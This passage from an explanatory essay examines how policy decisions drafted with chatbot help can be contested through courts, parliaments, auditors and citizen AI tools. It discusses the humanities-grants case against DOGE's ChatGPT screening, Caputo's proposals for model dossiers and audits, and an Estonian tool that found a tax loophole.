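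Some loss of trust may also be deserved. If the minister discloses that a chatbot chose the options and nobody looked for others, people have good reason to trust the decision less. A rule that protected her from that reaction would defeat the purpose of disclosure.

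## How can a decision be contested after it is made?

Suppose the housing minister caps rents in four of the five cities and discloses that a chatbot helped draw up the options. Disclosure alone doesn't lower the rent of a tenant in the fifth city. To get the decision changed, she needs something specific to challenge, the right to challenge it, someone who must respond, a reviewer with power over the minister, and an effective remedy.

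### Why a general policy is harder to challenge

Most thinking about these conditions concerns decisions about individuals. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government, which had proposed contestability as one of eight ethical principles for AI. The submitters discussed what people should be able to contest, who may do so, who is accountable, what kind of review they should get and what redress should follow. Most envisaged using the complaints procedures, ombudsmen and courts that already deal with human decisions. The submitters were largely academics and companies, and Lyons and colleagues warn that the communities most affected by algorithms may have different views.

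Those procedures suit a refused benefit much better than a rent cap:

| What a challenge needs | Refused housing benefit | Rent cap that leaves out a city |
|---|---|---|
| Something to challenge | A dated letter with a reason | The text of the rule, which doesn't mention rejected or overlooked options |
| Someone entitled to challenge it | The applicant | Unclear, because the rule affects thousands of people in the same way |
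| Someone answerable | The authority that refused | The minister, who may not know how her staff arrived at the options |
| A reviewer with power | An appeals body that can look at the facts again | A court that checks whether the rule is lawful, not whether it is wise |
| A remedy | The benefit, with arrears | A new decision, which may be the same one with better reasons |

The second condition excludes many of the people a policy harms. Courts generally want a challenger to show that the decision affected her in particular. The tenant in the fifth city may be able to show this, but somebody who can't find a flat ten years from now because developers built too little has no case today. Some submissions proposed class actions, or letting organisations sue on behalf of those affected. The information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria went furthest and suggested that people whom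 an algorithm might affect in future should be able to contest it.

A person with a clear right to appeal may still not see what went wrong. Several submissions noted that discrimination is hard to detect from a single case. Any one of the twelve disabled tenants would face this difficulty.

A person may also win their case without changing the policy. For four years, an Australian system now known as "robodebt" compared welfare payments with tax returns and automatically sent demands for repayment. The law required the government to prove that a debt existed, but its letters pressed people to disprove it. Some people won appeals at a tribunal, partly because of flaws in the system itself, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund people only after a class action. Lyons and colleagues conclude that contestability should be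 the last line of defence. They also cite the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, which warns that governments have used the existence of an appeals process to argue against further oversight.

### What a court can already ask

In many countries a court can strike down a minister's regulation because of flaws in how she made it, but can rarely do this to an act of parliament. The grounds below therefore mainly help if the minister capped rents by regulation.

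A challenger can argue that the ministry gave inadequate reasons, didn't consult properly, or ignored something relevant. In the United States, arguments about inadequate reasons or ignored factors usually fall under the ban on "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, which requires agencies to engage in reasoned decision-making. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) points out that legal scholars have long known that this standard is hard for judges to enforce, but have assumed that the decision-makers under review are human.

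Challenging an agency's stated reasons is the weakest way to contest an AI-assisted policy. Courts mostly ask whether the agency's reasoning is plausible, not whether it is correct, and chatbots are very good at producing plausible reasoning. Caputo warns that judges may accept an AI-written explanation that has nothing to do with the real reasons for the decision. He adds that human officials also write pretexts, and that the law has never been very good at catching them.

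Some AI-written reasons fail because they cite evidence that doesn't exist. Caputo proposes requiring every explanation to cite specific material in the official record, and checking each citation against that record. An outsider can prove unusually easily that a source was invented, since she only has to look for it, and the ministry will probably be embarrassed enough to correct the document. But it may only replace one reference with another. If the minister chose the exemption for new buildings partly because of a study that never existed, she should reconsider the exemption, and a corrected list of references doesn't show whether she did.

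Consultation gives challengers more grounds to contest a decision. Under American law, a final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the agency's proposal, so that people have had a fair chance to comment on it. If the ministry proposed a cap for five cities and adopted one for four, tenants in the fifth could argue that they had no warning. Tenants could make the same argument about an exemption that first appeared after an adviser's last session with the chatbot. The disabled tenants could argue that the ministry invited comments and then failed to consider theirs, but they would first have to find out that their letters had ended up under "maintenance".

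The third ground applies when AI advice leaves out an option, which is its worst failure. If a housing charity proposed a housing allowance during the consultation, it could challenge the ministry in court for never considering it. The charity's case would be much weaker if nobody had raised the idea in time, because courts seldom fault a government for failing to consider every conceivable alternative.

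None of these arguments requires proof that anyone used AI. In one of the Australian submissions, the University of Queensland asked why it should matter whether a person or an algorithm made a decision, when the basis of the decision and the ability to appeal it matter more. Challengers can therefore attack the gap in the reasoning without seeing a prompt. It also means that the most useful thing a group can do is put its preferred option on the record early, in writing.

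### The humanities grants

The most important court ruling so far on officials' use of a chatbot is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, decided in May 2026. In April 2025 the Endowment, an American agency that funds research and culture, had cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She also held that officials of DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had in effect chosen the grants to cancel without legal authority to do so.

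*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two DOGE staffers put descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an inclusive experience for visitors, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. Its whole analysis of a study of the plastics industry's influence on city policy was "#DEI".

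The government argued that these exchanges had only provided context and had not tainted the final decisions. McMahon rejected this, ruling that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the chatbot's answers to justify one cancellation after another. By the same reasoning, the housing minister couldn't defend omitting a city by saying that the chatbot had left it out.

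The ruling is of limited use for contesting decisions based on ordinary policy advice from AI. The grant holders had received termination notices, so they had something to challenge and a clear right to challenge it. The cancellations would also have been unlawful if DOGE had picked the grants without AI, because it lacked the legal authority to cancel them. The plaintiffs also argued that cancelling grants en masse, without considering each one, was arbitrary and capricious, but this isn't among the three grounds on which McMahon ruled. The case therefore gives little guidance on how much chatbot use makes an otherwise lawful policy unreasonable. As a trial court decision, it also doesn't bind other judges.

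The evidence was also exceptional. McMahon had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, which the parties could obtain because there was already a lawsuit. The prompt stated the illegal criterion in plain English. Ascher, a lawyer who writes about AI in regulation, calls such direct proof extremely rare in constitutional cases. If the staffers had asked which grants least fitted the administration's priorities, they might have produced much the same list and left a far less damaging record.

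Even this victory came slowly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the court suspended the cancellations for the affected grant holders in July 2025 but would not order the agency to pay, because it believed only a different court could do that. Katalin Balog, a philosopher who had taken leave from teaching as a condition of her grant, was due to finish her book project in December 2025, four months before the final ruling. Because the Authors Guild brought its suit as a class action, the permanent order covers everyone whose grant DOGE had cancelled, including people who never sued.

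### A wider official record

Courts can only review what an agency has written down. In the United States, the official record of a rule normally contains the information the agency considered, the alternatives it weighed and its reasons. Caputo thinks this is no longer enough, because any reasons behind an AI system's answer lie in patterns of numbers that nobody can yet reliably interpret. He proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases.

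The dossier would state the system's purpose and whether a person reviews its output. It would describe the data behind the system, the tests the agency ran, the weaknesses those tests revealed and every later change. It would also name the responsible official and state what the supplier refuses to disclose. The amount of detail would depend on the stakes. Because the dossier would be part of the official record, a challenger could use its gaps in court, for example by arguing that the agency knew of a failure and did nothing.

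Caputo pairs the dossier with a rule he calls "deference to audit". If an agency has tested its system properly, kept the dossier up to date and had an independent body verify this, courts would presume that the technical parts of its decision are reasonable. Judges would be more sceptical of an agency that skipped these steps. A challenger could still defeat the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not by simply asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

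Caputo's rule is attractive because it rewards openness. An agency's lawyers now have good reason to write down as little as possible about a chatbot, since anything they disclose may help the other side. Under the rule, disclosure would also help the agency.

It works much better for systems that decide many similar cases than for policy advice. The cost of an audit per decision is

cost per decision = cost of the audit / number of decisions it covers.

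Suppose a thorough audit takes 2,000 hours. That is just over a minute per claim for an agency that uses the system on 100,000 benefit claims, but 667 hours per decision for the housing ministry if it uses its chatbot for three major decisions a year. Several ministries could share the work, but a court would still learn less from an audit of a general chatbot than from one of a benefits system. The chatbot may do well on every test and still give the minister a slanted brief because of how her adviser phrased the question. A presumption in the ministry's favour would then protect the part of the decision that the audit did not examine.

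For policy advice, the record should therefore also include the adviser's lists of options from before and after she used the chatbot. A judge can understand both lists without technical help. Unlike any description of the model, they would also show whether the ministry had considered the housing allowance.

Caputo suggests another kind of evidence, the share of AI recommendations that an official rejects. An official who never rejects any probably isn't reviewing them. But a low rejection rate may also mean that the advice is good. In the humanities case, the agency's acting head testified that its leaders had traditionally accepted more than 90 per cent of their advisory council's recommendations because they trusted the peer review behind them. A court therefore has to ask who examined the proposals before they reached the official. Panels of experts had done so for the council's recommendations,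 but apparently nobody had for ChatGPT's.

Caputo says his own proposal makes sense only if the cost of overseeing AI systems grows more slowly than their complexity. If the cost keeps pace, he writes, the dossier becomes one more layer of paperwork in a government that already has too many. No agency has tried the proposal, so we don't yet know whether it would meet this condition.

### What happens if the challenger wins?

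A court that finds a rule unlawful can usually set it aside or send it back to the government to reconsider. If a court set aside the rent regulation because the ministry had treated the fifth city unfairly, tenants in the other four would lose their protection. The court could avoid this by sending the regulation back while leaving it in force, an approach Caputo prefers when cancelling a whole rule would harm people the flaw didn't affect. He also suggests narrower orders, such as requiring the government to correct a particular failure in how it used the AI system.

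When a court sends a rule back, the ministry can return with the same policy and a better explanation. Agencies did this long before AI, but a chatbot lets them write the new explanation with almost no effort. A court could reduce this problem by telling the ministry what to reconsider, not just that its reasons were inadequate. For example, an official ordered to explain why the ministry rejected a housing allowance would have to think about that choice, though she might still ask the chatbot first.

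Suppliers may also make a decision harder to contest by claiming that test results or instructions are trade secrets. Caputo would let the court and the challenger's experts see them in confidence. He argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't decide matters that affect people's rights. This principle is harder to apply to a chatbot that only advised, but the court and experts could also see the minister's chats in confidence, including those that freedom of information requests don't reach.

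### Parliaments and auditors

Parliament, unlike a court, can change a rent rule simply because it is a bad rule. It doesn't need a harmed tenant to bring a case, and its members can question the minister in public about an option that nobody considered. This makes it the natural place to contest policy, but in many countries the minister's own party controls the majority, and its members have little interest in exposing a weak brief.

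The opposition may also lack the time to find the weakness. Caputo wants legislators' staff to use AI tools to search an agency's record, and he suggests that bodies that already serve all of Congress, such as its research service and budget office, could run them. Such tools could also alert legislators when an agency starts to interpret a familiar term in a new way. He accepts that no tool will help if legislators would rather not know, for instance so that they can blame the agency later.

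Auditors can act without waiting for a complaint. Caputo wants them inside each agency, in outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (which audits the federal government for Congress), and in a central office for the systems with the largest effects. Internal auditors know the work best but may share the blind spots of the colleagues they review. The outside bodies are more independent but would need money for technical staff. An audit office can typically only recommend changes, so its report matters mostly if a committee or a newspaper takes it up.

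Both kinds of oversight work best before a system is in routine use. Civil servants who work with AI in Amsterdam have argued that the city council should debate how an algorithm will carry out a policy, not just whether to adopt the policy. They also said that when a new council changes a policy after an election, nobody routinely updates the software that applies it. A ministry could make the same mistake with a shared prompt. If the previous minister's staff wrote a template that tells the chatbot to prioritize construction, her successor may get briefs that reflect the defeated government's priorities.

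### A citizen's tool in Estonia

Members of the public can now use AI to check laws too. Stokel-Walker reports that one Estonian built a program to look for mistakes in legislation, largely by telling an AI system what they wanted. The program flagged a flaw in gambling legislation that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal responded by encouraging parliament to consider using AI to check its own bills.

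The citizen did not have to meet any formal conditions for a challenge, such as bringing a court case or showing personal harm. A public text and politicians who were willing to listen were enough. The mistake was costing the treasury €2 million a month, so a year in court would have meant losing €24 million. But the method depends on the government's goodwill, which is easy to get when a mistake costs the treasury money and benefits casinos. The minister might be much less receptive to a tool that showed she had overlooked disabled tenants.

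The mistake was also relatively easy for a program to find because it was in the text. A program can compare clauses and find that a tax no longer applies to somebody. Comparing clauses won't reveal an option that the government never wrote down, but an outsider could ask several AI models what a rent law normally contains and check the bill against their answers. The report of the Estonian case doesn't give the number of false alarms the tool raised before it found this error or has raised since.

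False alarms matter more when everyone has such a tool. Suppose a ministry used to receive 40 objections to a draft rule, ten of them strong, and officials spent half an hour on each, or 20 hours in total. With AI, it receives 600 objections, 14 of them strong, and reading them takes 300 hours. Although there are more strong objections, their share has fallen from 25 to about 2 per cent, and a tired official may well miss some that she would once have caught. One of the Australian submissions raised this worry about contestability in general, that a flurry of objections might block decision-making and leave people waiting longer for redress.

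Caputo proposes that the ministry also use AI to handle the objections it receives. Software would group the objections by the issue they raise, and the ministry would respond to each group and publish how much weight it gave to identical letters. This would considerably reduce the reading time, but a concern raised by a small group of people could get lost again, as happened with the disabled tenants' letters. The ministry could guard against this with little extra work by publishing the groups before it responds and letting people object if theirs is in the wrong one.

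He also wants the government to offer everyone a tool that explains a proposed rule and helps people turn a worry into an objection that officials have to address. A tenant might write that the law "forgets people like me", and the tool could help her explain that a landlord under a rent cap has less reason to pay for a wheelchair ramp. The danger is that the ministry, which would control the tool, could use it to steer her towards objections that are easy to answer, or to describe the rule too kindly. Caputo would require the tool to present credible alternatives and the best arguments for them, and would have outside reviewers check samples of its answers. A breach of these requirements could itself be grounds for a lawsuit.

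Resources remain unequal, since the landlords' association can pay for better models, specialist lawyers and a hundred attempts at the most effective objection. Caputo replies that such groups already dominate consultations, so a cheap tool may still help ordinary people more because they start with so little. That is plausible for written objections but much less so for lawsuits. AI has made it easier to find flaws in a decision, but has done far less to get them fixed. A tenant with an excellent AI-written argument still has to pay a lawyer, wait a year and risk paying the other side's costs.
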